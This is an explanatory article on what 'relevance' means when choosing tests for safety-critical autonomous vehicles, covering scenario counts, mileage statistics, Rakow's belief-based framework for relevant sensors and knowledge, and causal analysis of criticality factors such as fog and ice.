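# Relevance in the testing of safety-critical autonomous systems

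## Why testing must be selective and what relevance means

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, drone or underwater vehicle, senses its surroundings and acts on them for long periods without a human operator. It is safety-critical if its mistakes can injure or kill people, so its makers test it in simulators, on closed tracks and on public roads. No test programme can cover everything the system may meet, so testers have to decide which situations to stage, which objects in them to count and which details to vary. Researchers use the word "relevance" for whatever should guide those decisions, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

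Most of this literature concerns road vehicles. Automated driving is the most actively developed domain of autonomous systems, according to *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the record of a 2024 seminar of safety engineers and machine-learning researchers. The ideas apply only partly to ships and aircraft. For example, a fixed-wing drone in trouble does not have a car's usual option of braking to a halt.

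### The vehicle and its tests

Testers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users. Its software has two main jobs, perception and planning. Perception turns readings from cameras and other sensors into an internal model of the surroundings, including features such as lanes and the position and speed of a cyclist. Planning uses that model to choose the vehicle's movements. An error in either can lead to a crash. For example, if perception fails to detect a cyclist, the vehicle may hit her even when planning works correctly.

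The makers also specify the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, traffic) for which they design it. The ODD of a city robotaxi might include rain but not snow.

Testers use scenarios to describe what happens within the ODD. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) defines a concrete scenario as a function that assigns a scene to every instant. In its small, fully specified example, a single road user starts at position (−50, 100) and moves with the constant velocity (10, −5) for 20 units of time, ending at (150, 0).

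An abstract scenario gives its parameters ranges instead of fixed values. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a car that cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle while another vehicle occupies the lane to the left. Each parameter ψ of this scenario, such as the gap between the two cars, has a range [a, b], and picking one value x from every range produces a concrete scenario. Many engineers call the version with ranges "logical", and Neurohr and colleagues reserve "abstract" for descriptions that state constraints in a formal logic. The tester has to choose concrete cases from either kind, so "abstract" can cover both.

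A tester cannot script the ego vehicle's path, because the test exists to find out what that path will be. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines a test case as the ego vehicle's starting state plus the complete movements of everything else. The ego vehicle responds, and a mechanism called an oracle checks the run against stated properties, such as the absence of collisions, and returns "pass" or "fail" for each.

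### Too many cases and too many miles

Suppose the cut-in has ten parameters: the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, the duration of the lane change, how hard the other car then brakes, the grip, curvature and slope of the road, the rain and the light. If each can take ten values, there are 10<sup>10</sup>, or ten billion, concrete scenarios. If a simulator needs ten seconds for each, one computer would take about 3,200 years to run them all, and a thousand computers would take a little over three. That covers only one manoeuvre, and an eleventh parameter with ten values would multiply the work by ten.

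Ten values are also rather few. Spread evenly between 0 and 130 km/h, they are more than 14 km/h apart, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only between 60 and 65 km/h. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) call exhaustive testing of an ODD infeasible because the number of combinations grows so quickly. They add that testers divide continuous quantities into arbitrary steps, which weakens any claim to have "covered" the domain.

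Combinatorial testing is a standard way for software engineers to reduce the number of tests. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes it as a cornerstone of scenario generation. The tester requires every combination of, say, two values to appear in at least one test, rather than every combination of all ten. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, for a total of 4,500. A single test covers 45 of them, so at least 100 tests are needed, and a known design uses 121, compared with ten billion for full coverage. This reduction assumes that no fault requires three particular values at once. If the car fails only on a wet road, in low sun, with a short gap, those 121 tests may well miss it.

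Instead of choosing test situations, testers can drive the vehicle in ordinary traffic, where situations occur in their natural proportions. The difficulty is that deaths are very rare relative to the distance driven.

Let *p* be the probability of a death in any one mile. A vehicle with that rate gets through *n* miles without a death with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate lies below *p*, a tester needs *n* so large that a vehicle as bad as *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

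(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. For a rate of one death per 100 million miles, *n* is about 300 million miles without a death.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, to calculate a required test distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. The death rate rose during the pandemic but has since almost returned to its earlier level. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.10.

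Driving 300 million miles is now within reach. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But the rule of three applies only to a record with no deaths. A single death raises the distance needed for the same claim to about 474 million miles. The rule also assumes that the vehicle doesn't change, whereas developers keep revising the software. Troubitsyna and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may be tempted to argue that a crash does not count because the next version has fixed its cause. And 300 million miles without a death only puts an upper bound on the rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%.

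More common harms require far fewer test miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a few million could be enough for injuries and reported crashes, if the vehicles performed perfectly. But this evidence arrives only after the vehicle has shared the road with the public, which is too late for a developer deciding about next month's software. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, says simulation has become essential because exhaustive real-world testing is costly, impractical and dangerous. Someone still has to choose which scenarios to simulate.

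### A relation with several places

In testing, something is relevant *to a goal*, *for a given system*, *in a given situation*, if leaving it out could change whether the system meets the goal. The same thing may therefore be relevant for one goal, system or situation and irrelevant for another. Ordinary speech is too crude for testing because it makes relevance sound like a property that a thing has or lacks, as when we say that pedestrians are relevant to a car and clouds are not.

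Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, starts with an autonomous car approaching a pedestrian crossing where people want to cross. The car has to slow down whatever the colour of their shirts and however many of them there are. But the number of people affects how long they take to cross, and therefore whether a detour would be quicker. If, for example, two people clear the road in 5 seconds, a school class takes 40, and the detour adds 20, the car should wait for the two people but take the detour when the class is crossing. Group size is therefore relevant to the goal of a short journey but not to the duty to slow down, and shirt colour is relevant to neither. The car must still detect whether anyone remains on the crossing, but it has to wait whether one person is left or five.

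An engineer who removed journey time from the list of goals could also stop requiring the perception system to count pedestrians at crossings. Rakow assumes that engineers rank the goals of each mission, and gives the example of a motorway trip on which the car must meet a time limit, obey a speed limit, keep a safety distance and, by all means, avoid severe collisions. The information the car needs to avoid a collision therefore ranks above the information it needs to arrive on time.

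Relevance also depends on the system under test, which is easy to overlook because testers usually have only one vehicle in front of them. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, each with a reaction time of half a second. One brakes at 8 m/s² and stops within about 19 metres. The other carries a heavy load, brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs about 31 metres. If a pedestrian standing at the kerb 25 metres ahead steps out now, the first vehicle can stop with 6 metres to spare, but the second cannot stop in time and should already have slowed. Her presence at the kerb is therefore relevant to the heavy vehicle at a distance where the lighter one does not yet need to slow down for her.

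The relevance of a fact depends on the situation. Rakow considers a road that turns slippery on a cold, wet January morning. The first measurement of the road's grip may determine whether the car stays in its lane. A second measurement one millisecond later is worth almost nothing, because an engineer can build in the rule that slippery roads stay slippery for a while. The fact and the car are the same both times, but by the second measurement the car has already recorded that the road is slippery.

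Rakow borrows much of this from librarians and search engine designers, who have long treated relevance as a relationship between a document and someone's need for information. A library user can state that need, but for a car, engineers have to derive it from the goals. Rakow attempts this with a formal definition, which says roughly that the relevant information is what the system cannot lose without performing worse.

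### Information, objects, scenarios and results

Rakow also quotes the information scientist Patrick Wilson, who wrote in 1973 that relevance "is not a single notion, but many". This is true in the testing literature, where researchers use the word for at least four kinds of things.

Rakow considers the relevance of information, meaning the facts that planning uses, such as the size of the group. Others consider the relevance of objects, because a perception test has to specify which of the hundreds of things in view a detector must find. A pedestrian can be a relevant object even when most facts about her are irrelevant information. Test programmes consist of scenarios, and Zhao and colleagues call a scenario relevant if it can occur within the ODD and is challenging for the vehicle, so that it might cause a failure. This definition depends on the system being tested, since a scenario that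 challenges one vehicle may be routine for another.

Finally, a test result may or may not be relevant to the claim that a tester wants to support. Li and colleagues say that a test has "limited relevance" if the ego vehicle meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it drive through without changing anything. The vehicle passes, but a reckless one would pass too, so the result is no evidence of how either vehicle treats traffic lights.

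Confusing these senses can lead to poor tests. Shirt colour is irrelevant as information at the crossing, but if a camera has trouble picking out dark clothing at night, colour is worth varying in a scenario because it may determine whether perception detects the pedestrian. Rakow's example therefore does not justify dressing every simulated pedestrian in white.

### Two ways to choose wrongly

A relevance criterion is a rule for deciding which objects or scenarios a test must include and which it may leave out. It can err by treating something that could contribute to harm, like the dark clothing, as irrelevant (wrongful exclusion), or by treating something that could not contribute to harm as relevant (wrongful inclusion).

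These are errors in choosing what to test. Li and colleagues warn of errors in judging the results, namely "false rejection", where a tester fails a vehicle for a crash that no vehicle with its brakes could have avoided, and "false acceptance", where the pass criteria are too lax. Better criteria can correct both of those errors, but they can't make up for a scenario that nobody ran.

Including something irrelevant in a test wastes effort and sometimes produces a misleading score. One needless parameter with ten values turns a billion cut-in scenarios into ten billion. In a perception test, including many harmless objects can make a detector look better than it is. A detector that finds 990 of 1,000 objects scores 99%, even if the ten it missed were all pedestrians in the lane. Still, most of the burden falls on the testers themselves, and they have some chance of noticing the problem. If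 a parameter never changes the results, they can drop it next time.

Wrongly excluding a case gives no such signal, because the test record looks clean without it. Road users, who had no say in the choice, bear the consequences. Even a sensible tester might make this mistake by assuming that a vehicle which passes a hard version of a scenario will pass the easier ones, and skipping those. Li and colleagues examined eight openly available autopilots for this kind of consistency and a related property, and most fell short.

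All this argues for including things when in doubt, but only up to a point. Suppose one more simulated test costs $1 and could prevent $10 million in harm. The test is worth running if its chance of preventing that harm is better than one in ten million, which is a very low threshold. But ten billion such tests would cost $10 billion, which could not then be spent on other tests.

Some relevant faults may matter far more than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each would cause a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents as many failures as removing a thousand 5,000-year bugs. A 5,000-year bug in a car could still kill someone, so testing for it is not, strictly, a wrongful inclusion. A yes-or-no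 criterion of relevance would therefore not distinguish between the two kinds of fault.

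## What the system must know to reach its goals

A car can fail because it lacks a fact, so testers want to know which facts it needs. Rakow roughly defines these as the facts whose loss would make the car perform worse. This definition is ambiguous when two pieces of information serve the same purpose. If a car measures its speed in two independent ways, it can lose either measurement but not both, so it is unclear whether both are relevant or neither is. Information scientists had faced the same question about documents long before it arose for sensors.

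### Premises that an answer needs

In 1971 W. S. Cooper defined relevance by means of logic. Mizzaro (1997) recounts the definition in *Relevance*, a history of the concept that covers about 160 papers. A sentence *s* is relevant to a statement *r* if it belongs to a minimal set of premises *M* that entails *r*. In symbols,

*s* ∈ *M*, *M* ⊨ *r*, and *M* ∖ {*s*} ⊭ *r*.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so *r* follows from *M* but no longer follows if *s* is removed. In a minimal set, this is true of every member. A sentence that helps to prove the opposite of *r* is also relevant. A document is relevant if it contains at least one relevant sentence.

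Suppose the question is whether a car can stop before it reaches a stalled lorry. The system has stored the sentences "the lorry is 30 metres ahead", "the road is wet", "on a wet road the car needs 40 metres to stop" and "the lorry is green". The first three together entail that the car cannot stop in time, and the proof fails if any one of them is removed. The sentence about the lorry's colour is not in any minimal set that proves this conclusion.

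If the car also has the result of a brake test from a moment ago, "the car needs 40 metres to stop here", then this and the distance together entail the same conclusion, so there are two minimal sets. Cooper counts a sentence as relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set. Every sentence in either set is therefore relevant, even though the car could reach the conclusion without the brake test, or without the wetness and the rule. By this standard, both of the car's speed measurements are relevant.

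Cooper's definition leaves out the user, so the same sentences are relevant to someone who has never heard of the lorry and to someone who is looking at it. In 1973 Patrick Wilson tried to improve on this with what he called situational relevance, which takes into account the user's situation, goals and existing information. He also wanted to allow premises that make a conclusion probable without proving it. According to an encyclopedia article published by ISKO, a society for the study of knowledge organisation, Wilson thought libraries should index writings by their possible usefulness to individuals, but saw little hope of this happening. His idea may suit cars better than libraries, because a car's makers write down its goals, while librarians cannot know every reader's goals.

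Later accounts distinguished more kinds of relevance. Tefko Saracevic separated how well a text matches the query, the topic, the reader's state of knowledge, the task and the reader's motives. A report of road works can match the topic of a driver's question and still be useless to a driver who has already heard it. Mizzaro classified relevance along four dimensions. The first is what a library supplies (a document, a surrogate such as its title, or the information a reader takes from it). The second is the version of what the user wants (the problem, the need as the user perceives it, the request in ordinary language, or the query as typed). The third is whether the two match in topic, task, context or any combination of these, and the fourth is time. At any one moment, the first three dimensions give 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 kinds of relevance.

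Rakow keeps the situation, the goals and the time from these accounts, with the car's goals in place of a reader's query.

### How much of the world to model

*Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?* (Damm and Finkbeiner, 2011) asks how much of the world engineers must model to find a good control strategy. A strategy is a rule for choosing the system's next action from what the system has observed so far. The perimeter is the set of phenomena that the model includes. Each extra phenomenon makes the model larger, so it is worth including only if it leads to better strategies.

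Damm and Finkbeiner think it is often unrealistic to require a winning strategy, which is one that meets the goals whatever happens. Their example is a driver assistance system that must keep the car safe and, as a lower priority, avoid braking. A warning appears when there is an obstacle ahead. Braking then keeps the car safe unless a tyre fails at the wrong moment, and because a tyre can always fail, the system has no winning strategy.

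They therefore compare strategies on the same sequence of events. In a model without lanes, a warning could mean an obstacle in the car's own lane or in the next one. The car should brake in the first case, but in the second, braking needlessly violates the lower-priority goal. So neither "brake at every warning" nor "never brake" is better in both cases. Adding lanes to the model helps because a warning then appears only when the obstacle is in the car's own lane, which makes braking at a warning at least as good as never braking or braking all the time.

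This relation is called remorse-free dominance. Strategy *t* dominates strategy *s* if, for every sequence of disturbances and every run that *t* could then produce, *s* could produce a run that is no better. For example, suppose an aircraft is approaching an airport in dangerous winds. Without a wind sensor, the autopilot tries to land and may succeed or crash. With the sensor, it breaks off the approach and gives up any chance of landing. The informed strategy dominates because the uninformed one could have ended in a crash.

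Damm and Finkbeiner call a world model optimal if it already yields a strategy that stays dominant however much detail engineers add later. They also distinguish what the model contains from what the system senses. For example, the obstacle must be in the model, but the system doesn't need to sense it directly as long as it receives the warning.

### The world and the car's picture of it

Rakow builds on this work but uses separate models for the world and for the car's picture of it, which may be wrong. The running example is a road divided into tiles. The ego vehicle starts at position 1 and drives forward one tile per step. Its goal is to turn off at position 2, across the opposite lane. Another car starts at position 4 in that lane and drives towards the ego vehicle. This car is either slow, moving one tile per step, or hasty, moving two tiles in its first step and one per step after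 that.

After one step, the ego vehicle is at the junction. A slow car is now at position 3, so if the ego vehicle turns, both reach the tile at position 2 and collide. A hasty car is already at position 2 and moves on to position 1, which leaves the tile free. The ego vehicle should therefore turn in front of a hasty car but not a slow one. It cannot observe the other car's type or position, only its colour, which in this world is red for hasty cars and blue for slow ones.

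The framework has six ingredients:

| Ingredient | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Design-time world model | The engineers' formal description of the domain, which serves as the truth during design | The tiles, the two cars and their possible moves |
| Prioritised goals | Statements about whole runs, ranked by importance | First, never collide; second, make the turn at some point |
| Observations | The facts that the vehicle can read off, correctly or not | Its own position and the other car's colour |
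| Built-in knowledge | Statements that the vehicle treats as true | Red cars are hasty; a turn is possible only at position 2 |
| Possible beliefs | The finite stock of pictures of the world that the vehicle can represent | A hasty car is coming; a slow car is coming |
| Belief formation | The rule that turns past observations and current knowledge into a belief | Trust the latest colour reading |

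"Belief" here means the set of worlds that the vehicle's software currently treats as possible, each with a past, a present and possible futures. The vehicle tries out its options in all of these worlds and looks for an action that should give the best result in every one. Sometimes there is no such action. In Rakow's example, a car needs the shortest way to a filling station that may be on the left or on the right, so neither turn is best in both worlds. The engineer then has to add a sensor, add knowledge or change the goals (for instance, to "if you are uncertain, choose the safe option"). The rest of the framework assumes that the engineer has done so.

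The vehicle then plays a game against its environment. At each step, both choose an action at the same time, and the two actions together determine the next state. A strategy achieves the goals up to priority *n* if goals 1 to *n* all hold in every run, whatever the environment does.

Rakow judges the vehicle by comparing it with an imaginary one that observes every fact in the design-time world model. Belief formation "conserves the relevant" if the real vehicle, acting on its beliefs, does as well as the imaginary one. The beliefs don't have to be accurate. An engineer may, for example, allow the vehicle to mistake a giant flower pot for a litter bin, since it has to steer around either.

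### Right actions from wrong beliefs

Rakow uses faulty colour sensors to show that a system can hold a false belief and still succeed. One sensor swaps red and blue at a distance but works properly when the cars are less than two tiles apart. The vehicle starts with a false belief about the colour, but the belief is true by the time it reaches the junction, which is the only place it has to decide. The colour is therefore relevant after the first step but not before it.

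Another sensor permanently swaps the colours. If the vehicle relies on it and correctly knows that red cars are hasty, it makes the worst choice every time. It turns in front of the slow car and drives straight on when the other car is hasty. The sensor still provides all the necessary information, because swapped colours distinguish the two types as well as true ones. An engineer who knows about the fault could add a rule that reverses the vehicle's choices.

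Rakow therefore defines a weaker and a stronger version of conservation. Under the weaker version, *some* rule from beliefs to actions must do as well as full observation, even if the actions make no sense given the beliefs. Under the stronger version, *every* strategy that always picks an action that looks best given the current belief must do as well as full observation. The permanently swapped sensor satisfies only the weaker version. The definitions of relevance use the stronger version because an autonomous vehicle chooses its own actions.

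But a vehicle can pass even the stronger test while it always believes the wrong colour. In this example, the sensor again swaps the colours permanently. When a blue, slow car approaches, the vehicle believes that the car is red, but it also wrongly believes that the right response to a red car is to drive straight on. The two mistakes cancel out, so the vehicle acts as well as if it knew the truth.

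This belief is good enough for avoiding a collision and making the turn, but if someone told the vehicle to follow a red car, it would follow a blue one. The more demanding the goal, the less likely the vehicle is to reach it with a false belief. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel) proves that an agent able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The model must be more accurate if the goals are more complex or the agent performs better. A tester therefore cannot infer from good driving on one task that the vehicle's beliefs about its surroundings are right, or that they are good enough for the next task.

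### Sufficient and minimal

Conserving the relevant means that the vehicle has enough. To find out whether it has more than enough, Rakow looks at three things an engineer can change: the built-in knowledge *K*, the observations *O* and the set of possible beliefs *B*. The combination (*K*, *O*, *B*) is **weakly relevant** for a given world model and list of goals if it meets two conditions:

1. It is sufficient: some way of forming beliefs that agree with *K* conserves the relevant.
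2. It is minimal: no combination that is smaller in at least one of the three respects, and larger in none, is also sufficient.

Relevance is called "weak" here because more than one combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs may pass. An engineer may be able to replace a sensor with a piece of knowledge, or add a sensor and need less knowledge. To get a more definite result, the engineer fixes two of these three elements and tests the third. A set of observations is **relevant**, given the knowledge and the possible beliefs, if it is weakly relevant and no other set of observations is.

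Rakow illustrates this with a car whose only goal is to work out its past average acceleration. It can observe its position, its speed and the time, but the position readings are wrong when it rains. If the car accelerates steadily from 10 m/s to 16 m/s in 3 seconds, it can use speed and time to calculate its average acceleration as (16 − 10) / 3 = 2 m/s².

The car must first calculate its speeds if it uses position and time. It covers 1.01 metres in the first tenth of a second and 1.61 metres in the tenth of a second starting at 3 seconds. This gives speeds of 10.1 and 16.1 m/s, and again an acceleration of 2 m/s². But if rain shifts the last position reading by 30 centimetres, the later speed becomes 19.1 m/s and the acceleration 3 m/s², which is 50% above the true value.

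If the car knows nothing about the weather, {speed, time} is the only set that is both sufficient and minimal, so it is relevant in the full sense. {position, time} is not sufficient because it fails in the rain, and {position, speed, time} is sufficient but not minimal.

If the car knows that it will not rain, {position, time} becomes sufficient, so two sets are weakly relevant and neither is relevant in the full sense. The speed sensor has not changed, but the car can now use position and time instead.

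A computer can settle such questions for finite models. Rakow assumes finitely many states, observations, pieces of knowledge and possible beliefs, and rounds off quantities such as speed, so there are only finitely many smaller combinations to check. To find out whether any way of forming beliefs would work for a given combination, the computer changes the game so that the vehicle chooses a belief at each step instead of an action. The vehicle may choose only beliefs that agree with the built-in knowledge and make the corresponding action look best. An existing algorithm can then search the changed game for a successful strategy, and any it finds is also a successful way of forming beliefs.

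A decidable problem can still take a long time to solve. To find out whether a vehicle with 20 sensors could manage with fewer, it is enough to check the 20 sets that leave out one sensor, rather than all of the more than a million smaller sets. A vehicle can always ignore an extra reading, so if no set of 19 is sufficient, no smaller one is either. But each check may take an enormous amount of computing time, because the time needed to search for a strategy can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the goals. As a rough illustration, 2 to the power 2<sup>*n*</sup> is 256 for *n* = 3, about 4 billion for *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6.

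### Spare sensors

Rakow acknowledges that there may be several minimal sets, in which case the question "is this relevant?" has no definite answer. This is useful to a designer because it shows where there is a choice, but minimality doesn't determine which set to choose. For example, a set with one expensive laser scanner and a set with three cheap cameras can both be minimal, since neither contains the other.

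Backup sensors raise a more serious objection, which Rakow does not discuss. Suppose a car has a clock and two identical speed sensors, A and B. {A, time} is sufficient, and so is {B, time}, so {A, B, time} is not minimal. But engineers install the second sensor because the first may break. If each fails on one trip in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. A tester who covered only one minimal set would never check whether the car switches properly from A to B, which would be a wrongful exclusion.

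The engineers can fix this by adding the failure to the world model. If the model allows either sensor, but not both, to stop giving readings, neither is sufficient alone and the pair becomes minimal. If a faulty sensor can also give a wrong speed without any sign of a fault, two sensors are not enough, because the car cannot determine which one is correct. It needs three, so that it can use the majority reading. The acceleration example already works this way, because its model includes the rain as a sensor failure.

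The repair doesn't work if the model allows all the sensors to fail together, because then no number of sensors lets the car do as well as an imaginary car that observes everything. No set of sensors is sufficient, so no sensor is even weakly relevant, although each additional one makes a total failure less likely. The framework has no probabilities, so it can't express this benefit, and the engineers have to decide beforehand which failures are likely enough to include in the model.

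Testers could also return to Cooper's rule and treat a sensor as relevant if it belongs to *some* minimal set. A and B would then both qualify, even in a model without failures. In the acceleration example, the clock belongs to every minimal set, while position belongs to one only if the car can rely on dry weather. This rule classifies each sensor, whereas Rakow's definitions apply only to whole sets. It is also the more cautious rule for choosing tests, though it does not determine how many spares are enough. Minimality is optional, however. *What does AI need to know to drive*, by Grundt, Rakow and colleagues, requires only that the knowledge added to driving software be sufficient.

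### When no strategy can guarantee the goals

Rakow's definitions score a strategy by the goals it achieves in *every* run. This creates another problem, because all strategies get the same score if none can guarantee even the most important goal. Damm and Finkbeiner had pointed out the source of this problem twelve years earlier.

Taken literally, the definition can imply that nothing is relevant, a consequence Rakow does not draw. Suppose the engineers make their world model more realistic by adding a burst tyre, which sometimes makes a collision unavoidable. Even a vehicle that observes everything can then no longer guarantee that it will avoid collisions. A vehicle without sensors does just as well by this measure, so the smallest sufficient set of observations is empty.

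The junction example has the same weakness even without a burst tyre. When the other car is slow, no strategy can both make the turn and avoid a collision, so no strategy can guarantee more than the first goal across all runs. A vehicle can guarantee that goal by always driving straight on, without looking at the other car. The colour would therefore not be relevant, although the decision in the example is supposed to depend on it.

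One solution is to attach conditions to the goals. If the second goal is "turn if the other car is hasty", a vehicle that observes everything can guarantee both goals, but one that always drives straight on cannot, so the colour becomes relevant again. Likewise, the first goal could be "never collide unless a tyre bursts". But that goal no longer constrains the car after a burst, when it should still brake and steer as well as it can. The engineers would need further goals for such cases.

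Remorse-free dominance seems the better solution. It compares strategies on the same sequence of events, so a burst tyre in one run does not hide the difference, in all other runs, between a vehicle that brakes for obstacles and one that ignores them. Rakow's framework could probably adopt it without changing its other parts, but someone would have to rework the definitions and proofs.

### From a design question to a test

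For a tester, the most useful result is a list of facts that scenarios must vary. Tests have to include rain if a car calculates its acceleration from position and time, but can leave it out if the car uses speed and time, because rain doesn't affect that calculation, unless rain matters to another goal. The list also shows when each fact matters. At the junction, tests should vary the colour the vehicle reads when it has to decide, but a wrong reading one step earlier does no harm.

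Built-in knowledge can be false, so it needs its own tests. Whenever a rule replaces a sensor, the tester should stage a scenario in which the rule fails. The rule "red cars are hasty" can fail in two ways. If a hasty car is blue, the ego vehicle takes it for a slow one, drives straight on and misses its turn. If a slow car is red, the ego vehicle turns in front of it and they collide, so this case is more urgent to test.

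However, an analysis with Rakow's framework would never lead to that test, because the design-time world model contains no slow red cars and the framework treats that model as true. If the world model is incomplete, the computer can return a verdict that is mathematically correct but wrong on the road. Rakow leaves the gap between the model and reality to later stages of design, and lists the robustness of beliefs against unexpected events as future work.

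The framework also cannot represent what one road user thinks about another, such as "that driver thinks I am going to stop". Rakow argues that safety-critical systems usually make cautious assumptions and do not need such reasoning. That is plausible for emergency braking, but less so when two cars reach a narrow bridge at the same time and each has to predict whether the other will give way.

Rakow intends the method for early design, when engineers are still choosing sensors and their models are simple and abstract. The examples involve two cars on a few tiles or a single calculation, and the method has not been tried on a large scale. Once the software exists, a computer can still check whether it conserves the relevant, as long as a finite set of explicit rules describes how the software forms beliefs. Many driving systems use neural networks, whose internal states are hard to translate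 into a list of possible worlds. Testers of such a system can mainly change its inputs and see whether its behavior changes.

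## Causes of failure and mere correlates

A factor can be common in accidents without causing any of them. Suppose fog and ice both tend to form on cold, damp mornings. Crashes will then be more frequent in fog even if ice causes all the extra ones. If the vehicle's radar works just as well in fog, a tester who adds fog to every scenario and leaves out ice will miss the danger. To choose what to vary, testers need to know whether changing a factor would change the outcome.

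### Factors that accompany danger

*Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) defines a criticality phenomenon as a concrete influencing factor in a scenario, or a combination of such factors, that is associated with increased criticality. Criticality is roughly the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues. Examples of criticality phenomena are heavy rain, a slippery road and a hidden pedestrian. The definition requires only an association, so it covers correlates as well as causes.

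A search for 166 such factors in GIDAS, a database of reconstructed German accidents, found 116 of them in 15,417 urban accidents involving passenger cars. Most accidents had several factors at once. Five was the most common number, and two accidents had 17.

The same study ranked the factors by how many accidents involved them per billion kilometres driven. Strong braking came first with 476, ahead of intersections with 457 and reduced friction with 203. Strong braking can cause a crash if the car behind is too close, but it is often a driver's last attempt to prevent one, in which case the danger causes the braking. The ranking also doesn't compare accidents with ordinary driving. Two road users were on crossing paths in 55% of the accidents, but if the same were true of 55% of uneventful trips, crossing paths would not even be associated with accidents.

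A database that contains only crashes can also show associations that do not exist on the road. Suppose that every crash requires either ice or a distracted driver, and that the two are unrelated. Then every driver who crashed on a dry road was distracted, but only some of those who crashed on ice were. An analyst might wrongly conclude from these records that ice makes drivers pay more attention.

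Some factors are linked to a crash only through several intermediate steps. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) gives the example of a kindergarten. At pick-up time there are children near the road, some of them behave unpredictably, and cars have to brake harder. A simulated kindergarten without children would only be scenery, so there is little point in varying the building alone. But a real vehicle could use the building as an early warning that children may be nearby.

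### Intervening on a causal graph

*Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of relevance. A phenomenon is associationally relevant if measured criticality is sufficiently higher when it is present, or if experts think it matters. It is causally relevant if bringing it about would raise measured criticality enough. The analyst decides how much is enough and drops the phenomenon if its causal effect is too small.

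The method comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The analyst draws a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that A may directly influence B. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence. No path that follows the arrows may return to its starting point. The phenomenon becomes a variable *X* with two values, present (*cp*) and absent (¬*cp*), and the graph ends in a criticality metric φ, such as braking distance.

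An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets *X* to the value *x* and deletes every arrow that leads into *X*. The rest of the graph stays the same. *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of *Y* in those cases where *X* happens to equal *x*, while *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) is its probability if somebody sets *X* to *x* in every case. The average causal effect of the phenomenon is the difference between two expected values:

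ACE = *E*(φ | do(*X* = *cp*)) − *E*(φ | do(*X* = ¬*cp*)).

Koopmann and colleagues illustrate this with heavy rain, scoring a short braking distance as 0 and a long one as 1. In their made-up data, heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 40% to 60%, so the expected values differ by 0.2 and their ratio is 1.5.

Whether a phenomenon causes failures depends on how the analyst defines it. Koopmann and colleagues cite an American definition of heavy rain that starts at 7.6 mm an hour and a German one that starts at 10 mm, so rain of 8 mm an hour is heavy only under the American definition. If the threshold is so low that drizzle counts as heavy rain, the causal effect may disappear.

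### Ice, fog and braking distance

Here is a small graph for a car whose sensors work equally well in fog:

cold, damp weather → ice → long braking distance → collision

cold, damp weather → fog

Suppose an autonomous car makes 100,000 emergency stops behind a stationary vehicle, 20,000 of them in cold, damp weather. In that weather, half the stops are on ice and 80% are in fog, independently of each other. In other weather, no stops are on ice and 5% are in fog. The car collides in 10% of stops on ice and 1% of the rest.

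| | Stops | Stops on ice | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 20,000 | 8,000 | 920 | 4.6% |
| No fog | 80,000 | 2,000 | 980 | 1.2% |

The collision rate is almost four times as high in fog, although the graph has no arrow from fog to braking distance or collision. The difference arises because 40% of the foggy stops are on ice, compared with 2.5% of the others. Interventions give a different picture:

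| Intervention | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| Fog at every stop, or at none | 1.9% |
| Ice at every stop | 10% |
| Ice at no stop | 1% |
| Long braking distance at every stop, with or without ice | 10% |
| Short braking distance at every stop, even on ice | 1% |

Intervening on the collision, for example by towing the stationary car away at the last moment, changes none of the earlier factors. According to this graph, a tester could replace the ice with anything else that lengthens the braking distance, such as a heavy load. Real ice also makes steering harder, so the graph would need another arrow and the replacement would no longer be equivalent.

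Nobody has to create fog to work out that it has no effect. An analyst can compare foggy and clear stops in the same weather, and then weight the results by how common each kind of weather is:

*P*(collision | do(fog)) = 0.055 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.019.

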